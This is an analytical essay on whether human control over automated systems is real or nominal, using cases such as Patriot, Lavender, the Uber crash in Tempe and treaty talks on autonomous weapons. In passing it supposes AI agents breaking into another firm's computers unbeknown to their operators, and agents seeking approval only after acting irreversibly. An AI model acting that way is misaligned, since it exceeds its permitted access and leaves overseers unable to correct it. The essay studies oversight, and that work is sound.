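Patriot is an American air-defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, its computer classifies them by how they fly, and a small crew in a control station sees them as symbols on a screen. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three aircrew.

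The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared indicating that an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, killing both people on board the Tornado.

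The crew formally made the decision to fire, but they knew very little. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and a Tornado coming in to land fit them. The battery's communications equipment was on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had no wide view of the airspace. They lacked one set of identification codes, and the Tornado's equipment for answering the other set had a fault that its crew didn't know about. If the battery's crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

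John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, describes the F-18 case in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the first shooting, commanders kept launchers on standby so that somebody would take a second look before anything fired, but the system stayed in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference produced a ballistic missile track where there was no missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters told his batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. In automatic mode, however, the first launcher to become ready would fire, and one did. Its missile searched for the nonexistent target and hit the F-18.

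So the tactical director in effect gave an order to fire without realising it. Hawley thinks he either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. An army board recommended a formal reprimand because he had not aborted the missile in flight.

For someone focused on harm, what Patriot prevented also matters. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and that none caused damage or deaths. In two of its eleven engagements (18%), Patriot shot down friendly aircraft, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down about one aircraft per 20,000 sorties. The board still recommended giving operators more control, because a largely automatic procedure suited to heavy missile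 attacks was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft.

More human control could also have led to deaths. After the second shooting, the Air Force stopped Patriot crews from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get approval. Hawley writes that the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war, and that luckily no more ballistic missiles came.

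### How the operator's job shrank

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. There was little else at that altitude to hit by mistake, and in a nuclear war people would have tolerated a high risk of error. Patriot operates in lower, busier airspace, so when the army first fielded it, official guidance was to leave the automatic mode off.

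In the 1991 Gulf War, the army used Patriot's automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. Official figures credited Patriot with destroying 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel. According to *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a congressional report later put the figure below 9%. But by then the army had decided that the system worked, and it cut its crews' training and experience. The paper cites an account in which a 22-year-old lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision to fire at the Tornado.

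Hawley had warned of this kind of trouble in a 1992 paper. The people supervising an automatic system have almost nothing to do for hours, then have seconds to work out whether the machine has made a mistake. An army general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Long quiet periods also encourage automation bias, which Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. American rules require "positive human control" over such weapons, but Hawley says that in practice a "warm body" at the control station has been enough to satisfy them, which is only nominal control.

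Bode and Watts think the problem extends well beyond Patriot. They catalogued automated features in 28 air-defence systems and examined failures involving four of them. They think decades of upgrades have moved operators from active control to passive supervision and left them a minimal but impossibly complex role. They propose that operators should understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to go wrong, understand the situation around it, and be able to question its output. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fell short on all three.

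Two of their other cases fit the argument less well, because more trust in the machine might have saved lives. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew disregarded instruments that correctly showed whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. In 2020 an Iranian operator shot down a Ukrainian airliner after his superiors had warned him to expect cruise missiles. He tried to ask for authorisation but couldn't get through, and he had about ten seconds to decide. Bode and Watts infer that he was probably operating the system manually, since airliners and cruise missiles fly so differently that the computer would not have confused them.

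Bode and Watts argue that governments have used these systems for so long that a very small human role has come to seem normal, without anyone deciding that it should. Wood argues that people who accept missile defences cannot consistently demand control over every attack. Bode and Watts could reply that people accept them partly because they assume somebody is in control of them.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

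Lavender is a program that the Israeli military has used in Gaza to identify suspected militants. A person approves each strike, so the system isn't strictly autonomous. Much of what the public knows about it comes from an April 2024 investigation by the magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call, based on interviews with unnamed Israeli intelligence sources. The military disputes the account.

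According to press reports, Lavender marked tens of thousands of people as suspects. Early in the war, according to the investigation quoted by Longreads (2024), officers could adopt the program's lists without having to check why it had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. One source said he usually spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mostly to make sure the target was male. Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza* adds the claim that the army knew the program was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. Fortune (2024) reports that Israel had previously allowed such assassinations only after a thorough assessment had found that the target was a senior Hamas operative.

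The army gives a very different account. In a statement quoted by The Conversation, it says analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the definitions in international law. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, says the army describes the system as a tool for managing intelligence. The army also rejects "outright" the accusation that such tools are part of a policy of killing tens of thousands of people, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024).

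These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the army describes what its analysts are supposed to do and the sources describe what, by their own account, they did. An analyst could also confirm that a target fits a legal definition without asking why the program picked him. But the 20-second figure is one person's estimate of his own habits, and outsiders can't verify it or tell how typical it was.

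If the press account is right, the officers had only nominal control. Checking that a target is male would catch a woman the program had marked by mistake, but not a man with no connection to Hamas. RUSI suggests that such shallow reviews probably result from automation bias, tiredness and pressure to approve large numbers of targets.

The shortage of time would also have a different cause from that of the Patriot crew, who had a minute because a missile seemed to be a minute away. An analyst reviewing a list of names has no such deadline, at least until someone locates the people on it. Ten minutes on each of 30,000 names would take 5,000 hours, about a month's work for 20 analysts. An Israeli intelligence officer reportedly said that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all", but it looks as though the army could have staffed a proper review of the names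 and didn't. Renic and Schwarz argue that such systems are meant to expand the number of targets, and if so, careful review would have defeated their purpose.

Reporting on targeting in 2026 gives a better idea of how widely armies use AI than of how much control people keep. Mother Jones reports that the Pentagon has used AI-powered weapons and tools, including Anthropic's Claude, in the American and Israeli war against Iran, and that many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine steer themselves for the last 500 metres of an attack. It doesn't say who approved particular strikes in Iran, what they knew or how long they had, so the use of Claude might have involved careful human judgement or almost none. A person who has picked a tank and sent a drone at it has made a fairly specific decision even if the drone flies the last 500 metres alone, as long as nothing important changes on the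 way.

### The test driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates such crashes, reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was travelling at about 45 miles per hour. It tracked her from then on but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

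Uber's design did not let the software brake hard in an emergency to make a collision less severe. That was the job of the operator in the driver's seat, who had been on the road for about 19 minutes. She was looking down towards her phone for much of the approach. She looked up about a second before the crash and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her less hard. It gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to address automation complacency, in which people stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had also switched off the warning and automatic braking systems that Volvo had built into the car, without fully replacing them. Five months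 before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one (Streetsblog SF, 2019, citing Bloomberg).

This operator had more real control than the Patriot crew because she could see the road, she had a steering wheel and a brake, and nobody had trained her to trust the car without question. But she wasn't paying attention, and that was partly her own fault. Anyone can find it hard to concentrate on an empty road, but it is easy to know that one shouldn't look at a phone.

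The NTSB's finding depends on the driver having been attentive beforehand. A distracted driver takes about 8 to 15 seconds on average to regain awareness of the surroundings after a car signals her to take over, and at 45 miles per hour the car travels 160 to 300 metres in that time. So even if Uber's car had sounded an alarm the moment it detected Herzberg, a typical distracted driver would not have fully understood the situation before the collision, though she might still have braked. A company that expects a driver to take over within a few seconds therefore needs her to watch the road the whole time.

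Uber could have made that more likely by keeping the second operator or monitoring whether operators were looking at the road. The NTSB later recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for dealing with inattentive operators before testing their cars there.

### The nearest person takes the blame

The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for what can happen to people in these jobs. A car's crumple zone buckles in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to the failure takes the blame for a system they could not control, which protects the reputations of the machine and the organisation behind it.

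*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch et al., 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that meets a difficult situation on the motorway and abruptly hands full control to the person inside. If the car crashes, that person is formally the driver, but the designers left them too little time and information to do anything useful, so blaming them makes them a scapegoat for a bad design.

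The tactical director in the F-18 case comes close to this. He gave an ambiguous order that became lethal because of the system's automatic mode, and the army board proposed to reprimand him. Hawley thought that was unfair because the crews had done what the army trained them to do. He also suspected the board of hindsight bias, since the evidence for aborting the missile looked much clearer afterwards.

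The Tempe crash is a less clear example. Arizona prosecutors charged the operator over Herzberg's death and did not charge Uber, which fits the pattern. But the operator had a real chance to prevent the crash, so she wasn't merely a scapegoat, and the company's failings don't remove her share of the blame. If this was unfair, it was because so little of the blame fell on the people who had decided that one person alone in the car would be enough.

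Sparrow feared that nobody would answer for what an autonomous weapon did. Elish's idea points to the opposite danger, that institutions dislike a responsibility gap so much that they blame whoever was closest. Putting a person in the loop then solves the problem only formally, and that person is blamed unfairly. The tracing condition, which requires the responsible person to understand the system, is meant to prevent this, but a court or an army board can still punish somebody who doesn't meet it.

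### Officials who cannot say why

Eyal Weizman, an architect who investigates human rights abuses, lost his permission to travel to the United States without a visa after an algorithm flagged him as a security risk. The official handling his case said he didn't know what had triggered the flag. The official would need details of fifteen years of Weizman's travels to work out whether he was a threat.

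The official could have spent a week on the file, and he had some authority over what happened next, but he had no basis for agreeing or disagreeing with the algorithm. A program that looks for patterns people would miss will often produce labels that people can't evaluate. The traveller then has to give up his privacy, and perhaps that of the people he met, to rebut an accusation that nobody can state. Weizman wasn't physically harmed, but he had a serious complaint, which closely resembles Danaher's worry about the taxpayer who can't challenge her audit.

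Governments often promise that an official will check what an algorithm recommends. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 policies that call for such oversight. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some stress that officials may depart from its advice, and others ask for "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded that the evidence does not show people can do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make it easier for a government to adopt a faulty algorithm, because it can cite the official's checks as a safeguard and blame the official for any mistakes they miss.

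The first kind of policy is especially easy to satisfy. If the law forbids only fully automated decisions, an agency can comply by having a clerk click "approve". Green would instead require the agency, before using an algorithm, to justify its use, produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and get approval through a democratic process. This would move control from the clerk to the institution and the people it serves. The public would have considerable control because it could refuse an algorithm, although the proposal is sometimes taken as a case against human control.

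The people who run a system may also not know what it has done. Suppose AI agents that a company is testing break into another firm's computers, and the company does not find out for a week that its agents did it. If nobody is physically hurt, a count of deaths and injuries will not include the break-in. Yet for that week, the people responsible for the agents would have had no chance to correct what the agents had done, because they did not know about it.

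### Two readings of the failures

A defender of human control can say that these failures are evidence only against nominal control. Most of the people in these cases could not understand what the machine was doing or could not correct it in time. In several cases, somebody could have given them the understanding or ability they lacked.

| Case | What the person lacked | What might have supplied it |
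|---|---|---|
| Tornado | A view of the airspace and practice with false alarms | Working communications and better training |
| F-18 | Knowledge that the order would fire a missile | A clear warning of the mode the batteries were in |
| Lavender, on the press account | Time, and the evidence behind each name | More analysts or fewer targets |
| Tempe | Attention | A second operator, or monitoring of the first |
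| Weizman | The reason for the flag | A program that gives reasons |

This defence can't be tested if its supporters call control "nominal" whenever something goes wrong. They have to judge whether the person had enough time, knowledge and authority without looking at the outcome. By that standard, some disasters happened under real control. During the 2003 war, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site, and the crew of the Vincennes had accurate instruments. These cases count against the claim that control always makes people safer, but not against valuing control alongside safety, which is compatible with people in control making mistakes.

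The other reading is more damaging. An army, a car company and many public agencies all arranged for human control, but much of it was nominal, because organisations buy these machines largely to save time and staff, and real control takes both. If demands for human control usually end this way, they may leave people worse off than having no human check. Suppose a town requires a lifeguard at every swimming pool, and the pools hire lifeguards who can't swim. Parents watch their children less closely, and when a child drowns, the lifeguard goes to prison. The rule has made things worse, even though being rescued is as valuable as before.

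The town could scrap its rule or make lifeguards take a swimming test. Which is wiser depends on whether enough people can pass. In the Lavender, Tempe and Weizman cases, people lacked time, attention or knowledge mostly because of money, staffing and design, so these cases are better evidence against nominal control than against human control itself. Patriot is a harder case because Hawley, after decades of trying to improve its crews' performance, concluded that people can't reasonably be expected to supervise such a complex automated system reliably. He still thinks armies need automatic defences against large missile attacks. People can control weapons that fast mainly beforehand, by choosing the mode, the criteria and the airspace, and an army that relies on this should admit that nobody controls the individual shot.

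None of this refutes the claim that control is valuable in itself, since something can be valuable and often missing. But people who make that claim have their own reason to object to nominal control. If the woman sentenced by the algorithm is entitled to have someone weigh her case, a clerk who signs the sentence without reading her file does not give her that, and may make it harder for her to complain that nobody weighed it.

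## Attempts to measure control

It is hard to tell whether an officer controls a weapon. Investigators can count deaths and misidentified targets, but there is nothing so obvious to count when someone loses control. Critics therefore conclude that nobody could check whether an army had obeyed a rule requiring human control. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) reports that the United States has similarly criticised meaningful human control as too subjective and ambiguous to put into practice.

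Agreeing on a definition would not answer this objection, because people could agree that control requires understanding and still be unable to tell how much an officer understands. Weighing control against lives also requires a scale for measuring control. For the army that kept officers for 800 of its 1,000 strikes, the calculation relied on the assumption that it kept four-fifths of the control, which would be true only if the officers had full control of every strike they approved.

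### How much the operator changes

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) propose a measure of how much a person contributes to what the person and a machine do together. They call this contribution "causal responsibility", meaning influence on the outcome, not blame.

The measure uses entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. Suppose an operator fires at half the objects on her screen. An observer who knows nothing else has one bit of uncertainty about what she will do next, as with a coin toss. Now suppose the observer learns what the machine recommended. If she always follows its advice, no uncertainty remains. If she ignores it, all of the uncertainty remains. Her score is the share that remains:

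Responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the final action, Y is the machine's output, and H is entropy, so H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about the action for someone who knows the output. In the general version of the formula, Y also includes everything the machine detected and inferred. The score runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose the machine recommends firing half the time, and the operator follows its advice 95% of the time, whatever the advice is. Both actions are then equally frequent, so H(Z) is 1, and

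H(Z | Y) = −(0.95 × log₂ 0.95) − (0.05 × log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29

Her score is therefore about 0.29. Other operators of the same machine would score as follows.

| What the operator does | Score |
|---|---|
| Always follows the advice | 0 |
| Follows it 95% of the time | 0.29 |
| Follows it 75% of the time | 0.81 |
| Ignores it and tosses a coin | 1 |
| Always does the opposite | 0 |

An operator who decides by tossing a coin gets the highest possible score, though she would be a poor choice to control a weapon. An operator who always does the opposite of what she is advised scores 0, because anyone who knows the advice can predict her choice.

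The score also measures only how much the operator influences decisions, so it is the same whether the operator overrules the machine wisely or foolishly. Suppose the machine gives 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong, split evenly between the two actions. One operator overrules exactly those 50, and every final decision is right. Another overrules 50 at random, correcting two or three mistakes and adding 47 or 48, so about 95 decisions are wrong. Both operators score 0.29.

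The measure can also miss control that an operator has but does not need to use. An operator who checks every recommendation and would stop any bad one scores 0 if the machine makes no mistakes for a year, and so does a colleague who clicks "approve" without looking. A commander who confines a weapon to an empty stretch of sea also gets no credit for doing so, because the measure attributes everything that follows from the machine's output to the machine.

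Douer and Meyer also calculate what a perfectly rational operator of an autonomous weapon would score. They describe the operator and the machine by their detection sensitivity, which is how well each can tell targets from other objects. When the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the operator's, her score falls below 0.2, and when it is more than three times hers, her score is close to 0. In their model, which ignores time pressure, it makes no difference whether the weapon waits for her approval or fires unless she stops it. They conclude that simple demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

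A rational operator scores low because she rightly defers to a better machine, even though she might still be able to stop it.

Defenders of control can also use the model. Those low scores depend on the assumption that the operator and the weapon's designers agree about how bad each sort of mistake is. If they disagree strongly, for example because she cares far more about sparing civilians, her score can rise from below 0.1 to between 0.4 and 0.5, even when the machine is three times as sensitive. A person whose values differ from the designers' can therefore affect the decisions of a very accurate machine.

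### Contributing too much

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports an experiment in which sixty students played factory inspectors. They had to decide from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. Defective items were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green light showed how a machine had classified the item. For half the students the lengths overlapped more, which made the task harder. Every student worked with two machines, one that was right 69% of the time and one that was right 87% of the time.

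| Student's task | Machine | Ideal operator's score | Students' average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Weak | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Hard | Good | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| Easier | Weak | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Easier | Good | 0.47 | 0.60 |

Students with the hard task and the good machine contributed almost four times as much as they should have. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the light. They had 50 practice items with each machine and learned after every item whether they were right, so lack of feedback does not explain the result. A regulator who required operators to score at least 0.4 would have approved this arrangement and rejected one in which the students sensibly relied on the machine.

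### Scoring a single decision

After a disaster, investigators usually want to know about one decision, but nobody can calculate entropy from a single case. In 2011, the Swiss bank UBS lost more than $2 billion to unauthorised trading after failing to act on a warning from its own systems, and its chief executive resigned. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) ask whether people should always have to resign in such cases, and offer two measures that could help decide.

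One measure concerns what the person believed. It compares her beliefs with those she would have formed from the machine's information alone and from her own information alone. The closer they are to what the machine's information supported, the smaller her share. The other measure concerns how reasonable her action was, given what she knew. If U is the expected value of an action, the score is

Reasonableness = e^(U of the chosen action − U of the best action)

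It is 1 if she chose the best action and approaches 0 as her choice gets worse.

This is closer to a measure of good judgement, but an assessor has to supply the values. For an air strike, she would have to decide how bad it is to kill a civilian compared with letting a target escape. The score also depends on the units she uses, which have no moral significance. If an officer's choice was 1 point worse than the best one, he scores 0.37. If the assessor multiplies all the values by 10, their order and proportions stay the same, but his score falls to about 0.00005, and he could look completely irrational instead of slightly careless. The measure also gives a score of 1 to an officer who approves a strike without reading the file, if approving it happened to be best.

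### Questions for an assessor

Researchers at Delft University of Technology have tried to turn the tracking and tracing conditions into something engineers can use. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, propose four properties that a system should have. An assessor could check them by asking:

- Has someone specified the morally important situations in which the system may operate, and does it stay within those limits?
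- Do the people and the machine represent the task, and each other, in appropriate and compatible ways?
- Does each person's responsibility match their ability and authority to control the system?
- Is there a clear link between what the machine does and the actions of people who know that they are morally responsible?

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues illustrate the properties with two made-up scenarios, an automated car and a hiring program that scores video interviews by the applicants' facial expressions, words and tone of voice. The employer chooses the pass mark but gets no explanation of the scores. An assessor would probably say that the employer fails the third question's test, because he has the authority to reject applicants but can't tell whether their scores have anything to do with the job. She would still have to decide how much he needs to understand before it is fair to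 hold him responsible, because the four properties help her ask good questions but don't give her a measurement.

In *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019) counted the skills that a newly qualified driver must use without thinking, the rules they must follow consciously, and the pieces of knowledge they need in unfamiliar situations, for cars at each SAE level. Driving an ordinary car takes 128 skills, 254 rules and 65 pieces of knowledge. At Level 2, where the car steers and controls its speed but the driver has to supervise it, the figures are 114, 250 and 81. Partial automation therefore relieves drivers of a few routine skills but requires them to cope with more unfamiliar situations.

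That is a useful warning to people who design driving lessons, but it doesn't measure anyone's control. The counts come from a list of driving-test skills, an international convention on road traffic and descriptions of advanced driving courses, and the figures for more automated cars rest partly on inference. Checking the oil is given the same weight as braking in an emergency. The counts also cover only what driving a car requires, not whether any driver can do it.

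*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* offers an evaluation table for the tracing condition and applies it to engineering examples to find places where nobody could properly take responsibility. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes a similar method that rates how far each person involved can exert meaningful control and produces a score. The score makes designs easier to compare, but its reliability depends on the ratings.

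More recent recommendations concern when to assess control. *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (Calvert and Zgonnikov, 2025) reports on a workshop where 11 experts from universities, research institutes, industry and government complained that regulators lack clear legal guidance on how to assess control. The experts wanted drivers to undergo regular assessments instead of a single test, and wanted regulators to certify software updates as well as new cars. This makes sense, since a driver who understands her car may no longer understand it after an update. But the recommendations do not specify what the assessments should measure.

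Suryana's *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026) comes closest to assessing a real product. He analysed data from a driving simulator and what drivers of partially automated Teslas said about safety, trust, responsibility and their readiness to intervene. He found that recorded behaviour could show some of what the tracking condition requires, at least in particular interactions between driver and car, but not whether the tracing condition was met. An assessor therefore also has to ask drivers what they understand. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) likewise combines driving data with questionnaires and interviews, to compare cars that share the steering with the driver and cars that hand it over completely.

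Asking drivers how responsible they feel could also give misleading results. One proposition accompanying Suryana's thesis is that operators keep feeling responsible during automated driving only if they continuously see the situation as potentially hazardous. If this is true, a car that frightened its driver might score higher on a questionnaire about responsibility than one the driver felt safe in.

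### Military teams

Van Diggelen and colleagues want human control in teams of soldiers and robots to be assessed at every stage, from the first analysis to the final evaluation, and they think no simple checklist can do this. They suggest giving the people concerned a morally difficult task to find out which values are at stake. An assessor then has to check that people have enough time and information to make all the moral decisions, and that the machine carries out only decisions that people have made.

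Tests of operators need to cover planning as well as the mission itself, because people may have made the important decisions while planning it. Planners have more time to think but know less about what soldiers will find. A test on the first day might also underestimate control, since people get better at predicting a machine as they work with it.

It can be hard to tell whether the machine is making a moral decision. A torpedo that homes in on a ship chosen by an officer carries out his decision. A mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a particular ship has a little more autonomy, and an unmanned boat that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat has more still. Van Diggelen and colleagues accept that there is no clear boundary and leave the question to expert judgement, so two competent experts could inspect the same boat and disagree about whether it passes.

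They tried some of their methods with military users on a search-and-rescue task involving soldiers and robots. But the aim was to work out what such a team might look like, so the exercise does not show how much control soldiers keep over a weapon in combat.

### Decision times and override rates

Inspectors might prefer numbers they can read from a computer log, such as how long each decision took. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats twenty-second approvals, like those reported for Lavender, as a sign that nobody was really overseeing the system. Nobody can read a ten-page file in twenty seconds, so a very short time is good evidence of this. A long time is much weaker evidence that someone was overseeing it, because an officer required to spend five minutes on each target could do something else and then click "approve".

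Another simple measure is the override rate, the share of recommendations that people reject. A rate near zero might mean that operators approve everything or that the machine is excellent, while a high rate might mean that the machine is bad or that operators follow hunches. If engineers reduce a machine's errors from 50 per 1,000 to 5, a good operator's override rate should fall too, and an inspector who insisted on the old rate would push the operator to reject correct recommendations. Managers can also lower the rate by setting speed targets. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends that overriding a system should not hurt an operator's career.

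It also recommends training people on cases where the system is known to be wrong, and an assessor could use such cases as a test. The two operators who each overruled 50 recommendations had the same override rate and the same score of 0.29. If an assessor had planted the 50 errors, she would have seen that one operator caught all of them and the other only two or three. She would also need to count how often each operator rejected correct advice, since someone who rejected everything would catch every error.

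Planting errors is probably the best test available, but it only works where people agree on what counts as an error. An assessor can easily plant a photograph of a bus labelled as a tank, but it is harder to plant a strike that would kill too many civilians for the military advantage, because experienced officers may disagree about how many is too many. Operators may also concentrate harder if they know someone is testing them.

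Noticing a mistake is of little use to someone who can't do anything about it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring how well people intervene, how long it takes them, how much mental effort it requires and whether they can recover from the failure. A log might record that a user approved an action even if the AI agent asked only after doing something irreversible, which the paper calls "notification rather than control".

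### Adding up the parts

A regulator may want to combine these measurements into a single score. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes one, in which a state gets between 0 and 1 for each of five abilities. The score is a weighted average:

Control = 0.25 × understanding + 0.25 × prediction + 0.30 × overriding + 0.10 × time to intervene + 0.10 × auditing

The paper describes its weights for the five abilities as illustrative and reports finding no published study that would support particular weights. But better weights would not remove the main problem. Suppose a state understands and predicts its weapon perfectly, has a stop button that always works, and keeps complete records, but the weapon acts too fast for anyone to press the button. The state gets full marks for everything except time, so it scores 0.90. Control requires both understanding and time,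 and plenty of one does not make up for having none of the other. It would be better to set a minimum for each ability or to report the five results separately.

### Harm is hard to measure too

Defenders of control can reply that harm is harder to count than critics suggest. Even the insurance researchers who compared Waymo with human drivers had to judge which crashes people would have reported. Armies and human rights groups often disagree about how many of the people killed in a strike were civilians. Courts also put numbers on things that nobody can measure exactly. Douer and Meyer mention comparative negligence, a legal doctrine under which a court divides the cost of an accident among several people according to how much each contributed, although expert witnesses may disagree about the shares.

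Harm and control still differ somewhat. Better records would often settle a disagreement about how many civilians were killed, but even a perfect record of how an officer spent her twenty seconds would not settle whether twenty seconds was enough. A count of deaths doesn't settle how many deaths are acceptable either. In both cases, investigators can establish many of the facts, and someone then has to set a standard.

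One way to measure control is by how much harm it prevents. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less frequent and less severe. This measure suits an engineer who wants a safer machine, but it assigns no value to people's ability to stop a machine that is already safe.

### What an assessor can measure now

Existing methods could test each of the powers that make up control, at least in trials.

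| Power | What an assessor can measure | What she has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| To stop the system | How often and how quickly it stops when someone orders it to | How quick is quick enough |
| To understand it | How often people correctly predict what it will do in new situations | Who needs to understand it, and how well |
| To monitor it | How many planted errors people notice | Whether the planted errors resemble real ones |
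| To correct it | Whether people's changes improve the result | What counts as an improvement when values conflict |
| To make it follow people's aims | Whether its behaviour changes when the relevant facts change | Whose aims matter most |

The ability to stop a system is the easiest aspect of control to measure, and how well the system follows people's aims is the hardest, because someone must decide which aims count before an assessor can begin. Trial results may also overstate how much control people would have in combat, where they are tired and an enemy may jam the signal.

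Judgement is harder to test than any of these powers. An assessor could give a judge two case files that differ only in one morally important fact, such as whether the defendant has a young child, and see whether the sentences differ. But a good sentencing algorithm would also respond to that fact, so the test can't show that a person weighed it. The assessor could ask the judge for her reasons, but people can invent reasons after they have decided.

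An inspector can at least check whether a judge had the file, enough time to read it, and the authority to pass a different sentence. A judge who had all three may still have been thinking about something else, but one who never opened the file cannot have weighed its contents. It is therefore easier to prove that control or judgement was missing than that it was present, and proving it was missing is enough to enforce a rule against the worst cases of nominal control.

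## How laws and treaty talks have written control down

Governments have tried for more than a decade to write rules against nominal human control of weapons, and the European Union has written such rules for civilian decisions. These texts are good evidence of which words governments will agree to, but weaker evidence of what governments value, because a government may accept a phrase for reasons of its own or because it expects the phrase to place no burden on it. The changes a government insists on are often better evidence of its values.

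### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

The weapons talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal that all the others support. According to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, the members banned blinding lasers in 1995 but made so little progress on landmines that the countries wanting a ban negotiated one elsewhere.

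Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014, the year after the campaign group Article 36 started calling for "meaningful human control". By December 2021, 40 countries wanted new international law on these weapons, but that month's review conference could not agree to negotiate it. Human Rights Watch held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for the failure. The United States had proposed spending two years on a code of conduct, and Portugal had proposed a compendium of how existing law applies. The members agreed only to ten more days of talks.

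In 2023 they gave a group of government experts a more definite task. The group had to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), which is not an official record. An instrument could be a binding treaty or a non-binding statement of intentions, so governments that wanted a treaty and governments that opposed one could draft the same paragraphs.

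The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a working draft called the rolling text. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the draft by November 2024 included a ban on using weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025) reverses the nouns, to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

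"Meaningful" is vague, but it suggests a minimum level of control. "Context-appropriate" could mean a great deal of control in a crowded city and very little at sea, and somebody has to decide how much each context requires. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* lists questions the chair put to members about this, including whether the phrase reflected the fact that people can sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selects a target. Wood would answer that they can, while Human Rights Watch has wanted far more than indirect control.

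In the December 2025 version of the rolling text, the chair also moved the phrase on human control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains that he took it from the existing duties under international humanitarian law, the law that governs how wars are fought, and put it among the duties specific to autonomous weapons. The move made it easier to read human control as a new requirement, which several governments were determined to avoid.

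### The place of one adjective

The experts' last session opened on 31 August 2026. The draft under discussion referred to "human judgement and control". The chair suggested changing this to "control and human judgment", which left "human" describing only judgment.

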